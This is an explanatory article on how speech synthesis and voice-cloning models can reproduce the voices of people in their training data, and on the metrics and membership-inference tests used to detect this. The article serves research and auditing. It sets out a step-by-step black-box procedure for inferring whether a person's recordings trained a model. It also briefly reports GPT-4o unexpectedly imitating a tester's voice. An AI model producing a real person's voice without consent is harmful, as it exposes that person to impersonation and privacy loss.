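# Leakage of individual training speakers through speech synthesis and voice cloning models

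## What a speech model learns about a voice, and how leakage is measured

Text-to-speech models turn written text into spoken audio. Voice-conversion models change a recording so that the same words sound as if another person said them. Developers train both on recordings of real people, such as audiobook narrators and volunteers who read sentences for research collections. A training speaker is a person whose recordings were used to train a model or to fine-tune it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of new recordings. Developers want the model to learn speech in general, but some of what it learns is specific to the people in the recordings.

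People might be able to hear that a speech model was trained on someone's recordings, because it produces a voice they recognize. A statistical test might detect this even where no listener would notice anything. Proving it to the standard a regulator or court would want requires a test that almost never flags someone whose recordings the developer did not use.

### How a model comes to hold a voice

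Early neural systems with many voices kept a table with one row for each training speaker, and the user chose a voice by choosing a row. In *Deep Voice 2* (2017), each row was a speaker embedding, a short list of numbers learned along with the rest of the network. One model could learn hundreds of voices this way from a small amount of data per person, but it could speak only in those voices, because nobody else had a row.

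Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, replaced the table with a speaker encoder, a separate network that computes the embedding from audio. They trained the encoder on 36 million voice-search clips from 18,000 people to decide whether two clips come from the same person, a task called speaker verification. They trained the synthesis network on other, smaller collections. Given a clip of a few seconds from someone outside the training data, the system could then produce new speech in roughly that person's voice. This is called zero-shot text-to-speech. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes it as the most popular use case in the research literature, generally with a single clip of about three seconds.

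Many newer systems have no separate encoder. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in the zero-shot model VoiceBox. Developers hide part of a recording and train the model to fill the gap from the transcript and the surrounding audio. When someone uses the finished model, the reference clip replaces the surrounding audio. During training, the reference and the speech the model must produce come from the same recording, as they did in Jia and colleagues' system. So for every training speaker, training has rewarded the model for reproducing that person's actual recordings when given their clip and the matching words.

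Fine-tuning stores a chosen voice in the model's parameters. The survey *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) calls this speaker adaptation, or few-shot cloning when there are at most five minutes of audio of the new voice. *Data Efficient Voice Cloning for Neural Singing Synthesis* (2019) describes two methods. The developer can add a row to the speaker table and train only that row, or update all the parameters. Updating all the parameters tends to overfit when the new data are scarce, meaning that the model starts to fit those particular recordings instead of the voice in general, so developers usually stop after a small number of updates. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (2018) compared such methods on 108 speakers and found that fine-tuning the whole model worked best when there were more than five clips of the new voice. A developer who wants the best likeness therefore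 has a reason to choose the method that changes the most parameters.

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. The system keeps the words of a source speaker's recording, removes as much of that speaker's voice as it can, and renders the words in a target speaker's voice. As in text-to-speech, the target voice can come from a stored table, a short clip or fine-tuning. *SIG-VC* (2021), for instance, is a zero-shot system that works from speaker embeddings. Speaker anonymization uses the same operation to hide who spoke, with a pseudo-speaker, often an artificial voice, as the target.

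### What comes from the clip and what comes from training

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Whispers*, a study of how much fine-tuned models give away, write zero-shot synthesis as a function. In words:

output = F(text, reference; parameters)

The text and the reference clip come before the semicolon because the user supplies them each time, while the parameters come after it because they are fixed during training. The user already has any voice information contained in the reference clip, but voice information in the parameters came from the recordings of people in the training data.

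In a system that stores a table of speakers, the reference is just a row number. The row is a set of parameters, so the whole voice comes from training. When a zero-shot model imitates someone it was not trained on, the details of that person's voice come from the clip, and the parameters supply general knowledge of how voices vary. A model fine-tuned on someone and then given a clip of the same person gets the details of the voice from both the clip and its parameters.

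The last case is hard to measure because a single output does not show how much of the likeness came from the parameters and how much from the reference. Even a good imitation of a training speaker might have been just as good if the model had never been trained on that person. Isolating the effect of the parameters requires keeping the text and the kind of reference the same and varying only whether the person was in the training data. Jia and colleagues did something close to this. Listeners rated, from 1 to 5, how much the synthetic speech sounded like the real person. On VCTK, a collection of 109 speakers, most of them British, the average was 4.22 for people whose recordings had trained the synthesis network and 3.28 for people whom the researchers had held out. For comparison, two real recordings of one person scored 4.67, and real recordings of two different people of the same gender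 scored 2.25. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, the gap was much smaller, with 3.28 for training speakers and 3.03 for held-out speakers. Each group had only ten or eleven people, and the two groups were different people, so some of the difference may be because some voices were easier to imitate. *Zero-Shot Multi-Speaker Text-To-Speech* (2019) measured similarity by computer, on four training speakers and four held-out speakers, and also found that the synthetic speech was generally closer to the real voice for training speakers.

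Another way to isolate what the parameters contribute is to omit the reference recording. Kim and colleagues note that VoiceBox can generate speech from text alone, in a voice that no user supplied and that changes with the random noise from which each generation starts.

### Copying, reproducing and failing to hide

People in this field use "leakage" for three different events. These events involve different victims, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

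A model can copy a voice that a user supplies. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) describes a benign example, in which researchers used OmniVoice, a system trained on 581,000 hours of speech, to clone 80 children's voices and generate 200 utterances in each as training data for speech recognizers. The method works from short clips, and the children don't need to have been in OmniVoice's training data. Most public worry about voice cloning is about this kind of copying, and deleting a person's recordings from the training set does not prevent it.

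A model can also reproduce something it learned from a person in training. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on collections of speakers, then tested what an outsider could infer with only a few clips of a person and the ability to request speech from the model. They could usually tell whether that person's recordings had been used in the fine-tuning by how closely the output matched the person.

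A voice conversion or anonymization system can also fail to hide the source speaker. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025), entrants tried to work out which anonymized recordings came from the same person. The source speaker is at risk even if they never contributed training data.

Only reproduction is leakage of training speakers in the strict sense. Copying exposes the person in the reference clip, and failing to hide exposes the person in the input recording. In both cases the model receives the sensitive audio when it is used. These events can overlap, because a user can supply a clip of a training speaker. A test for reproduction therefore has to compare people who were in the training data with people who were not, under the same conditions.

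### Speaker embeddings and similarity

Listening tests are slow, so researchers mostly compare embeddings. An encoder turns a clip of any length into a list of numbers of fixed length, 256 of them in Jia and colleagues' system. Training pulls together the lists from one person's clips and pushes apart the lists from different people. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists A and B:

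cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of their vector lengths. The value ranges from −1 to 1, and higher means more alike. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. Speaker similarity is this value for two speaker embeddings.

Cosine similarity between speaker embeddings follows what people hear, up to a point. *Pretraining Strategies, Waveform Model Choice, and Acoustic Configurations* (2020) found a correlation of 0.89 between it and listeners' ratings. But the embeddings capture only part of a voice. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) tried to predict measurable features of speech from the embeddings of seven common encoders. They could predict average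 pitch and voice quality well, but mostly not speaking rate, the length of vowel-like sounds, or the variation in pitch and loudness. A clone with the right timbre but the wrong rhythm can therefore score high, though it might not fool someone who knows the speaker.

### Error rates, with a worked example

A verification system decides that two clips come from the same person if their similarity reaches a set threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system miss more true matches but accept fewer false ones, and lowering it does the opposite. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two error rates are equal.

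Suppose five pairs of clips from the same person score 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.31, and five pairs from different people score 0.58, 0.35, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.04. (The numbers are invented.)

| Threshold | True matches missed | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.55 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.45 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.30 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

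The errors meet at 0.45, so the EER is 20%.

The ideal EER depends on the application. A bank that checks callers' voices wants an EER near zero. Researchers who evaluate a cloning system often compare pairs of genuine clips with pairs of one genuine and one synthetic clip. Their ideal is 50%, which means that the encoder can't tell the clone from the person. In anonymization, the EER is the error rate of an attacker who tries to link recordings to speakers, and 50% means that the attacker is guessing. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) warns that a badly trained attacker also produces a high EER, which gives a false sense of privacy. The plan therefore assumes a semi-informed attacker, who has the anonymization system and trains a verification model on its output.

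Membership inference tries to determine whether a person or a recording was in the training data. One measure of its success is AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct against false accusations. AUC equals the probability that a random member, someone who was in the training data, scores higher than a random non-member. If the first five of the same ten scores belong to members and the other five to non-members, the member scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

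An average of this kind can hide whether a test finds members without many false positives. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that a test should instead be judged by how many members it finds at a very low false-positive rate, and they suggested 0.1% or less. Speech research more often uses the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of members the test finds when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members. In the invented data, a threshold of 0.60 finds three of the five members and flags no non-members. But measuring a 1% false-positive rate takes at least a hundred non-members, and the data has only five.

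Cai and colleagues' results show how far the two measures can diverge. They fine-tuned CosyVoice2 on VCTK and tested at two levels. At the speaker level (whether any of a person's recordings were used in fine-tuning), the AUC was 0.980 and the test found 85% of members at a 1% false positive rate. At the record level (whether one particular recording was used), the AUC was still 0.896, but the test found only 28% of members at the same false positive rate.

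Even the stronger result is some way from proof. Suppose an auditor runs the speaker-level test on 1,000 people, ten of whom were in the training data. The test would correctly flag eight or nine of the ten and wrongly flag about ten of the other 990, so more than half of its positive results would be false. A positive result is more likely to be correct if there were already good grounds to suspect that the person's voice was used. The 1% false positive rate also might not hold for other people, because Cai and colleagues measured it through repeated tests on non-members drawn from a pool of fewer than 50.

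### Reading a similarity score

Similarity scores from different speaker encoders are not on the same scale, as two studies of removing speakers from trained models show. Kim and colleagues scored 100 pairs of real LibriSpeech clips from the same person and 100 pairs from different people. The means were 0.66 and 0.09, and a quarter of the same-person pairs scored below 0.57 and a quarter above 0.76. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) used another encoder, with a filter that treats two clips as the same person only if they score above 0.86. With that encoder, cloned speech from the unaltered model averages 0.67 to 0.70 similarity to people other than the one it imitates. A score of 0.68 is therefore typical of the same person with the first encoder and of different people with the second.

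The 0.86 threshold is the default in the documentation for the encoder, Microsoft's *wavlm base plus sv*, which notes that the best threshold depends on the data. Thresholds also differ between encoders of the same design. SpeechBrain, a popular toolkit, defaults to 0.25 in the verification function that it illustrates with an ECAPA-TDNN encoder, while *SIG-VC* used a threshold of about 0.6 with its own ECAPA-TDNN encoder. Part of that difference may come from the procedure, since *SIG-VC* compared single clips with a speaker's average embedding, and averaging smooths out the variation from clip to clip.

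Changing the encoder can change rankings as well as scores. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of how well zero-shot systems represent queer and transgender voices, compared clones of two groups of speakers using three encoders. For the model ZONOS, the first group's clones were significantly closer to the real voices than the second group's with one encoder, significantly farther away with another, and no different with the third.

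Scores also tend to be too high when researchers grade a synthesis system with the same encoder that the system uses to represent the target voice. *SIG-VC* says its own scores are probably inflated for this reason. The 2020 study of pretraining strategies avoided the problem by training with one type of embedding and measuring with another.

Recording conditions also distort the scores, as Carbonneau and colleagues showed by splitting one person's clips into two groups and testing them against each other. Since there is only one speaker, the EER should be 50%, and it was when the split was random. When one group had the short clips and the other the long ones, it fell to between 30% and 39%, depending on the encoder. Adding moderate white noise to one group lowered it to between 15% and 38%. A simple filter that changes the tonal balance but leaves the speaker perfectly recognizable to a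 human lowered it to 1% for one encoder, as though two different people were talking. Matching the tonal balance again brought the figures back to about 50%. Carbonneau and colleagues advise comparing clips of similar length and checking noise levels on both sides. Membership tests that rely on these encoders have the same problem. If the members' clips are longer or cleaner than the non-members', the scores can differ even when the model has learned nothing about any of the speakers.

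## When a model's output sounds like someone in its training data

The most direct way to get a training speaker's voice out of a model is to pick that person from the model's list of voices. Fine-tuning a model on someone's recordings is almost as direct. It is less obvious whether a training speaker's voice can also appear when a user asks for an invented voice or gives the model a clip of somebody else.

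### Stored voices

A system with a table of speakers reproduces the voices of the people in the table by design. In *Synth2Aug*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used such a system to make training data for speaker recognition. Their table held 2,218 audiobook readers, who had recorded an average of about 500 utterances each. They generated 10,000 new utterances in each voice.

How closely a synthetic voice matches the real person varies a lot between training datasets. *Speaker Generation* (Stanton, Shannon and colleagues, 2021) measured this with cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, so 0 means a perfect match and larger numbers mean less similar voices. For a model trained on 30 minutes of speech from each of 1,100 Americans, the typical synthetic voice was 0.14 away from the same person's real recordings and 0.30 away from those of the nearest other person. For 1,230 audiobook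 readers with about 12 minutes each, the distances were 0.42 and 0.51, so the synthetic voice was still closest to the right person, but by a smaller margin. The difference between the datasets might be due to the amount of speech per person or the quality of the recordings.

### Fine-tuning on a person

*XTTS* (Casanova, Davis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what fine-tuning adds by comparing the same eight voices before and after. The researchers began with a zero-shot model that they had trained on about 27,000 hours of speech in 16 languages. They fine-tuned it on three English voices, three Portuguese, one Chinese and one Arabic, using about ten minutes of speech, apparently for each voice. They chose well-known or unusual voices, such as whispering ones. Then they gave the model clips of the eight people and had it speak in other languages as well as their own. Average speaker similarity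 rose from 0.5852 before fine-tuning to 0.7166 afterwards.

Real recordings of the 20 people in the paper's main English test scored 0.8952 with the same encoder. Fine-tuning therefore closed roughly two-fifths of the gap to real speech, though this comparison is rough because the 20 were different people.

The reference clip can't explain the improvement, because the model had a clip of the person both before and after fine-tuning. The recording conditions might explain some of it. Fine-tuning on someone's recordings also teaches the model their microphone and room, and Casanova and colleagues present the experiment as adaptation to new recording conditions as well as new speakers. Carbonneau and colleagues showed that encoders respond to both the speaker and the recording conditions. The result also comes from only eight voices, which Casanova's team picked partly because they were difficult.

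In *An Initial Investigation of Language Adaptation for TTS Systems under Low-resource Scenarios*, Gong, Cooper and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a multilingual model for 12 new languages with at most 100 recordings per language. In Italian, Japanese and Turkish, the languages for which they report similarity in detail, the model imitated people in the fine-tuning data better than people outside it. The likeness was better when two people had contributed 50 recordings each, or four people 25 each, than when ten or 20 people had shared the same total of 100. For people outside the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the original. The test was small, with two training speakers and four others per language and three sentences each, but it suggests that a person who supplies a large share of a small dataset is the most exposed. The next section covers membership tests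 on fine-tuned models, which measure the same effect.

### Invented voices

Some systems offer voices that are meant to belong to nobody. Stanton and colleagues built one called TacoSpawn, which works as follows:

1. Train a model with a speaker table, in which each row is a list of 64 to 256 numbers.
2. Fit a probability distribution to the rows. They used a mixture of bell curves, which describes where human voices tend to lie in the space of possible rows.
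3. Draw a random point from this distribution and give it to the model as though it were another row.

A distribution with a narrow peak at each training speaker's embedding would keep returning those speakers, while one with a few broad peaks mostly returns points between them. Stanton and colleagues used ten peaks for 1,100 speakers in their early experiments. When they fitted a distribution to half of the speakers, it described the other half about equally well, so it had not memorized individual embeddings.

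A new row could still sound like an old one, so they also compared the audio. They had the model speak many sentences in each voice, computed an embedding for each sentence and averaged the embeddings. Writing s for a training speaker's synthetic voice, g for a generated voice and d for cosine distance, they defined:

- s2s: for each training speaker, find the smallest d to any other training speaker, then take the median over all training speakers.
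- g2s: for each generated voice, find the smallest d to any training speaker, then take the median over all generated voices.
- g2g: for each generated voice, find the smallest d to any other generated voice, then take the median.

The s2s distance measures how far training speakers normally are from their nearest neighbor in the training data. If the generated voices are fresh draws from the same population, their distance to the nearest training speaker, g2s, should be about the same. A clearly smaller g2s suggests copying, because the generated voices are closer to real people than different people usually are to each other. A larger g2s means the generated voices are unlike any human in the data and may sound unnatural. If g2g, the distance between generated voices, is well below s2s, the system keeps generating nearly the same voice.

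Suppose five training speakers have nearest neighbours at distances of 0.18, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.25, so s2s is 0.20. The table gives invented distances from five generated voices to their nearest training speakers, for three systems.

| Generated voice | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
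| 5 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| g2s (median) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

System A doesn't appear to copy its training speakers. System B has a g2s far below its s2s and is probably copying four people. System C has the same g2s as System A, but its first voice is almost certainly a real person's.

Stanton and colleagues' own results look like System A's:

| Training speakers | s2s | g2s | g2g |
|---|---|---|---|
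| 1,230 audiobook readers | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 1,468 English speakers from four countries | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1,100 Americans | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

So the typical TacoSpawn voice was not a copy. But the medians can't rule out a few copies, as System C shows. The calculation also skips one training speaker for each generated voice, to keep the number of comparisons equal. The system used that speaker's gender and accent to generate the voice, so the voice could plausibly resemble them.

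Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PromptSpeaker*, got a less comfortable result. Their system takes a description such as "a husky voice from a middle-aged man", turns it into a probability distribution, draws a point and converts it into a speaker embedding for a zero-shot synthesizer. The training data with descriptions covered 792 Mandarin speakers. They used means where Stanton and colleagues used medians, and they added a useful yardstick, the distance between two samples of the same synthetic voice:

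| Comparison | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Same training speaker, both synthetic | 0.024 |
| Training speaker to nearest other training speaker | 0.113 |
| Generated voice to nearest training speaker | 0.085 |

Zhang and colleagues note that 0.085 is closer to 0.113 than to 0.024 and conclude that the generated speakers are probably new. But the generated voices are about a quarter closer to training speakers than training speakers are to each other, which leans towards copying by Stanton and colleagues' criterion. The mean covers only 20 descriptions and fits at least two explanations. Six of the voices could be copies at 0.024 and the other 14 new at 0.113, which would give a mean of 0.086. Or all 20 could be new but rather ordinary voices, in the part of the space where training speakers are most crowded.

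### Checking each voice against its nearest training speaker

To determine whether any generated voice sounds like a training speaker, the developer can check each voice separately. The developer finds the nearest training speaker and flags the voice if the distance is about typical for two samples of the same person. A person then listens to the flagged pairs. With a cut-off of 0.05, this check would catch the first voice of System C even though the system's g2s looks normal.

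A check for copying has to use the smallest distance between a generated voice and any training speaker. Huang and colleagues also sampled invented voices from a distribution fitted to their 2,218 speakers, and they report an average similarity of only about 0.185 between sampled and real training voices. This average can't rule out copying, because a perfect copy of one of the 2,218 would raise its own average by less than 0.001. To keep the set varied, they rejected any sampled voice whose similarity to an already selected one exceeded 0.4. Running the same filter against the training speakers would have checked for copying, but they applied it only between sampled voices.

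Choosing the cut-off is hard. In *PromptSpeaker*, the average distance is 0.024 between samples of the same voice and 0.113 to the nearest different voice, which is a wide gap. But in Stanton and colleagues' early experiments, two sets of sentences in the same synthetic voice were 0.15 apart on average, while the distance to the nearest different voice (s2s) was about 0.20, so any cut-off would miss some copies or flag some different voices as copies. The choice of audio to compare also matters. For the 1,230 audiobook readers, a person's synthetic voice was about as far from their own real recordings (0.42) as from the nearest other synthetic voice (0.41), because the encoder also reacts to traces of synthesis. A developer can avoid this by comparing synthetic speech with synthetic speech, but an outsider who has only the person's real recordings might miss an exact copy.

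A close match also needs a baseline, because the closest match tends to be closer when there are more people to compare. Lertpetchpun and colleagues gave the zero-shot model StyleTTS2 a clip of one person from a set of 15 and measured how similar the output was to the closest of the other 14. The average was 0.91 both for training speakers and for people outside the training data. Both averages were above the encoder's default same-person threshold of 0.86, so a score above it is not enough to show leakage. With 100 training speakers the average rose to 0.94, as expected with a larger group. A developer should therefore run the search on real people who were not in the training data, then flag only generated voices that come unusually close by that standard.

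### Voices designed from a description

Voice design, in which the user describes a voice in words and the model produces it, has become a standard feature of speech systems since 2025. Researchers mostly evaluate it by checking whether the voice fits the description. *VoiceSculptor* (2026), *AuK Technical Report* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) and *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) all report scores on versions of InstructTTSEval, a benchmark for following instructions about how speech should sound. *VoiceDesigner* (2026) evaluates the match to the description, sound quality and the usability of the voice. None of the four papers appears to measure how closely the designed voices resemble those of people in the training data.

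*MOSS-VoiceGenerator* (SII-OpenMOSS Team, 2026) is the best-documented case because its developers describe their data in detail. They trained on about 25,000 hours of speech, including about 5,000 hours from films, television dramas and series, and had other AI models write descriptions of the clips. Many of the training speakers are therefore presumably professional actors, whose voices the public might recognize. The team tried to keep benchmark material out of the training data, including by searching for overlapping transcripts. They evaluated the model with benchmark scores and blind listening tests of overall preference, fit to the instruction and naturalness, but did not check whether any designed voice resembled an actor in the data.

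That check would be useful because a description leaves most of a voice unspecified, and the model has to fill in the rest from what it learned. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* reports that current systems nearly always get the gender right but do worst on timbre, the quality that makes one voice sound different from another at the same pitch. A very specific description might also fit only one or two people in the data, leaving the model little else to draw on, though this is speculation that nobody seems to have tested. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether a sound-alike of an actor counts as the actor's voice.

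Another 2026 paper, *From Voiceprints to User Entities*, generated 120 voices for simulated users of a voice assistant from descriptions that varied pitch, speed, timbre, expression and accent. To keep the voices distinct, it used only the 50 that a speaker encoder rated as sufficiently different from each other. This hints that designed voices vary less than their descriptions, but it doesn't show that they resemble training speakers, because the paper compared the voices only with each other.

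For some systems, the check would take little compute. *TTSonic* (2026) describes a module that turns the description into a speaker embedding, which replaces the embedding of a reference clip. The developer could compare this embedding with those of the training speakers before generating any audio. MOSS-VoiceGenerator goes straight from the description to audio, so its developers would have to generate speech and compare that with the training speakers.

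### Imitating a clip

When a user gives a zero-shot model a clip of a training speaker, the model might imitate that voice more closely than it would the voice of someone outside the training data. Jia and colleagues found such a gap in 2018. Most later measurements show a small gap or none.

| Study and model | Measure of likeness | Training speakers | New speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, VCTK | Listeners, 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 3.28 |
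| Jia and colleagues, LibriSpeech | Listeners, 1 to 5 | 3.28 | 3.03 |
| Jeon and colleagues, Mellotron | Listeners, 1 to 5 | 3.34 | 3.25 |
| Jeon and colleagues, Meta-StyleSpeech | Listeners, 1 to 5 | 3.56 | 3.51 |
| Jeon and colleagues, own model | Listeners, 1 to 5 | 3.86 | 3.84 |
| Lertpetchpun and colleagues, StyleTTS2 | Cosine similarity | 0.87 to 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.90 |

Jeon, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Multi-Speaker TTS with Negated Speaker Representations*, trained their model on 53 hours of audiobooks read by 247 people and compared it with two earlier systems. For all three, listeners rated the likeness slightly higher for training speakers than for new ones, but the differences of 0.02 to 0.09 were well within the margins of error of nearly 0.2. The gap was much larger in spectral distortion, which measures how much the detailed frequency content of the synthetic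 recordings differs from that of the real ones. Their model's distortion was 5.59 for training speakers and 8.57 for new ones, while the two earlier systems had about 36% and 59% higher distortion for new speakers.

Spectral distortion is affected by the microphone, the room and the reader's delivery as well as the voice, and Jeon and colleagues do not say where the new speakers' recordings came from. If they came from another collection, these other factors could explain most of the gap between training speakers and new speakers. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that the model has learned details of a training speaker's voice that listeners don't notice.

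The other two studies are better on this point, though neither settles it. Jia and colleagues took their new speakers from the same collections as the training speakers, but their groups were very small. Lertpetchpun and colleagues used a single collection, LibriTTS-R, whose audio had already been restored. But their training speakers came from its clean part, and some of their new speakers came from a part with more difficult recordings. They also used one model, one encoder and no listeners, and similarities of almost 0.9 may be too high for the encoder to register much difference. None of the three studies reports matching the two groups' clips as Carbonneau and colleagues recommend.

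A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on different halves of a group of speakers, then test both copies on everyone. Each person would be a training speaker for only one copy, so the characteristics of their voice or recordings could not explain a difference between the two copies' results for that person.

The evidence so far suggests that in a good zero-shot model, most of the likeness comes from the reference clip, and any extra likeness for training speakers is too small for listeners to hear reliably. But Lertpetchpun and colleagues also found that training speakers were harder to suppress than strangers when they tried to remove people from the model.

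It is also unclear how these results carry over to the largest current systems. AuK learned from 1.95 million hours of audio across all its tasks, so each person's share should be smaller. But Ma and colleagues trained it to clone voices by pairing each recording with every other recording of the same person, in both directions. Someone with n recordings therefore appears in n × (n − 1) training examples, which is 90 for ten recordings and 9,900 for a hundred. Unless the developers corrected for this when sampling, people with many recordings count for far more in training than their share of the audio.

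The user can also leave out the clip, as in Kim and colleagues' VoiceBox example, or give AuK only a written instruction. The risk is then the same as with invented voices, and so is the nearest-speaker check.

### GPT-4o and the user's own voice

A model can also imitate the voice of the person talking to it, which may be mistaken for leakage of a training speaker. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that can hold spoken conversations, describes rare cases during testing in which the model answered in a voice resembling the user's. In one well-known example, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's.

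The model copied the voice from the tester's speech during the conversation, and could have done the same with someone whose recordings OpenAI had never used. This probably happened because a model trained to predict what comes next in a conversation will sometimes predict the other person's turn.

GPT-4o normally reproduced the voices of training speakers who had agreed to this. OpenAI had created a few preset voices with voice actors and used them as examples of ideal answers in the final stage of training. To catch departures from the preset voice, OpenAI added a classifier that checks the speaker as the model talks and ends the conversation if the voice is wrong. The company reported that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests. Such a classifier should also stop a stray voice from the training data, since it only has to recognize that the voice is not the approved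 one, but it would not identify the speaker.

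## Testing whether a speaker was in the training data

A developer can check for copying by comparing a generated voice with every training speaker, because the developer has the recordings. Someone who suspects that a company trained a model on their voice usually has only some recordings of themselves and, if the company sells access, the ability to request speech from the model. Speaker-level membership inference tries to determine, from a few clips of one person and the model's output, whether the training data contained any of that person's speech.

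The test clips need not be ones that the developer used. Chen, Zhang and Song (2023), in *SLMIA-SR*, define membership this way because people who want to check a model will rarely have the exact recordings from its training data. For example, an actor who sold studio sessions years ago might have only podcast interviews to test with. The definition also counts speakers as members whether they contributed a single sentence or 20 hours, although someone who contributed a single sentence is presumably much harder to detect. Testing for a particular recording is a separate problem, which the next section covers.

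### Earlier tests on speech and speaker recognizers

Researchers first tested this on models that recognize speakers or speech. Lomnitz, Lopatina and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing audio membership inference attack accuracy to chance*, attacked models that identify a speaker from a fixed list. Such models tend to give higher confidence scores to their training data, so the researchers trained a classifier on the top three scores. On LibriSpeech, 85.9% of the people it flagged were members, and it found 90.8% of all members. On noisier recordings the figures were 78.3% and 90.7%. Miao, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *The Audio Auditor*, tested speech recognizers with access only to their transcripts. Their classifier used how accurately the recognizer transcribed a person's clips, along with features such as speaking speed, and was right 78.81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.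 In a small trial on Apple's Siri, it was right more than 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues later attacked speaker recognition systems. Training makes these systems represent each person's clips similarly, so a training speaker's clips should be more tightly clustered than a stranger's. Using 103 features to measure this, and ten clips per person that were not in the training data, they found 10.2% of members on average at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

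### How the test works on text-to-speech

Cai and colleagues published the first version for modern text-to-speech models in September 2026. Their tester can't see the model's parameters or internal probabilities. The tester submits a text and a reference clip, and gets audio back. The procedure is:

1. Collect a few clips of the person and transcribe them. The main experiments use three.
2. Give the model each clip as the reference, with that clip's own transcript as the text. The model then has to say what the person already says in the clip. Cai's team calls this recitation.
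3. Repeat each request with five random seeds, because the output varies from run to run.
4. Join the generated clips end to end, and do the same with the real clips.
5. Compute one speaker embedding for the joined real audio and one for the joined generated audio, using a speaker verification encoder.
6. Take the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.
7. Call the person a member if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

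With E for the encoder, s₁ to sₙ for the real clips, g₁ to gₙ for the generated ones and + for joining, the score is:

score = cos( E(s₁ + … + sₙ), E(g₁ + … + gₙ) )

Joining the clips helps because speaker encoders are unreliable on short audio. On XTTS-v2, the hardest of the three models to test, joining the clips gave an AUC of 0.841, while computing an embedding for each clip and averaging them gave 0.772. The choice of encoder matters even more. Replacing the speaker embeddings with simpler descriptions of the sound's frequency content reduced the AUC on CosyVoice2 from 0.980 to 0.629 or lower.

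A good zero-shot model will imitate anyone whose clip it receives, so non-members also score high, and the test has to look for extra likeness in members. Cai and colleagues explain where that extra likeness should come from. During training, the model reproduces a recording with a piece of it as the reference, and recitation recreates those conditions. Training has already reduced the model's errors on members' recordings, and although an outsider can't see the training error, they can hear how close the reproduction is. For a stranger, the model takes the general character of the voice from the clip and fills in the rest with whatever is typical. A member's clip can also bring out details that the model learned in fine-tuning, such as the person's accent and subtle features of their timbre.

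If this explanation is right, the exact words should matter little at the speaker level. Consistent with this, the AUC fell only from 0.980 to 0.971 when the researchers replaced half of the content words in each transcript with near-homophones. An imperfect automatic transcript would therefore probably be good enough for the test.

The extra likeness is small. On CosyVoice2, members scored an average of 0.041 higher than non-members among men and 0.034 higher among women. Nobody would notice this difference in a single clip, and it is much smaller than the variation between two real recordings of the same person. The test can detect the difference because it joins several clips, repeats the requests and compares people under identical conditions.

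### What the attack found

Cai and colleagues tested three models, CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2, each fine-tuned on two speech collections. VCTK has about 400 recorded sentences per speaker, and British Dialect has 31 hours of speech from 120 native speakers of six regional varieties of English. The team drew 100 speakers at random from each collection and split them into two groups of 50. They divided the first group into members, whose recordings they used for fine-tuning, and non-members. The fine-tuning set contained 5,000 clips for VCTK and 3,000 for British Dialect. They used the second group only to train a stand-in model for the record-level attack.

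The AUC was above 0.8 in all six combinations. XTTS-v2 leaked least, with 0.841 on VCTK and 0.949 on British Dialect, perhaps because its fine-tuning leaves the part that produces the final sound unchanged, a point that the next section takes up. CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS came close to 1 on British Dialect. The researchers varied the set-up most for CosyVoice2 on VCTK:

| Set-up (CosyVoice2 on VCTK) | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
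|---|---|---|
| Main result: 3 clips, 5 repeats, 50,000 fine-tuning steps | 0.980 | 85.3% |
| 1 clip | about 0.87 | about 47% |
| 7 to 9 clips | close to 1 | about 95% |
| 1 repeat | 0.968 | 82.3% |
| Half of the content words replaced | 0.971 | 80.2% |
| 2,500 fine-tuning steps | 0.789 | 18.8% |

The experiment on the number of clips gave about 0.96 and 82% for three clips, slightly below the main result, which also used three, so differences of a few percentage points in this table don't mean much. Adding clips has a much larger effect, which levels off at seven to nine clips. The tester therefore needs little material and few requests, since three clips with five repeats each come to 15 requests.

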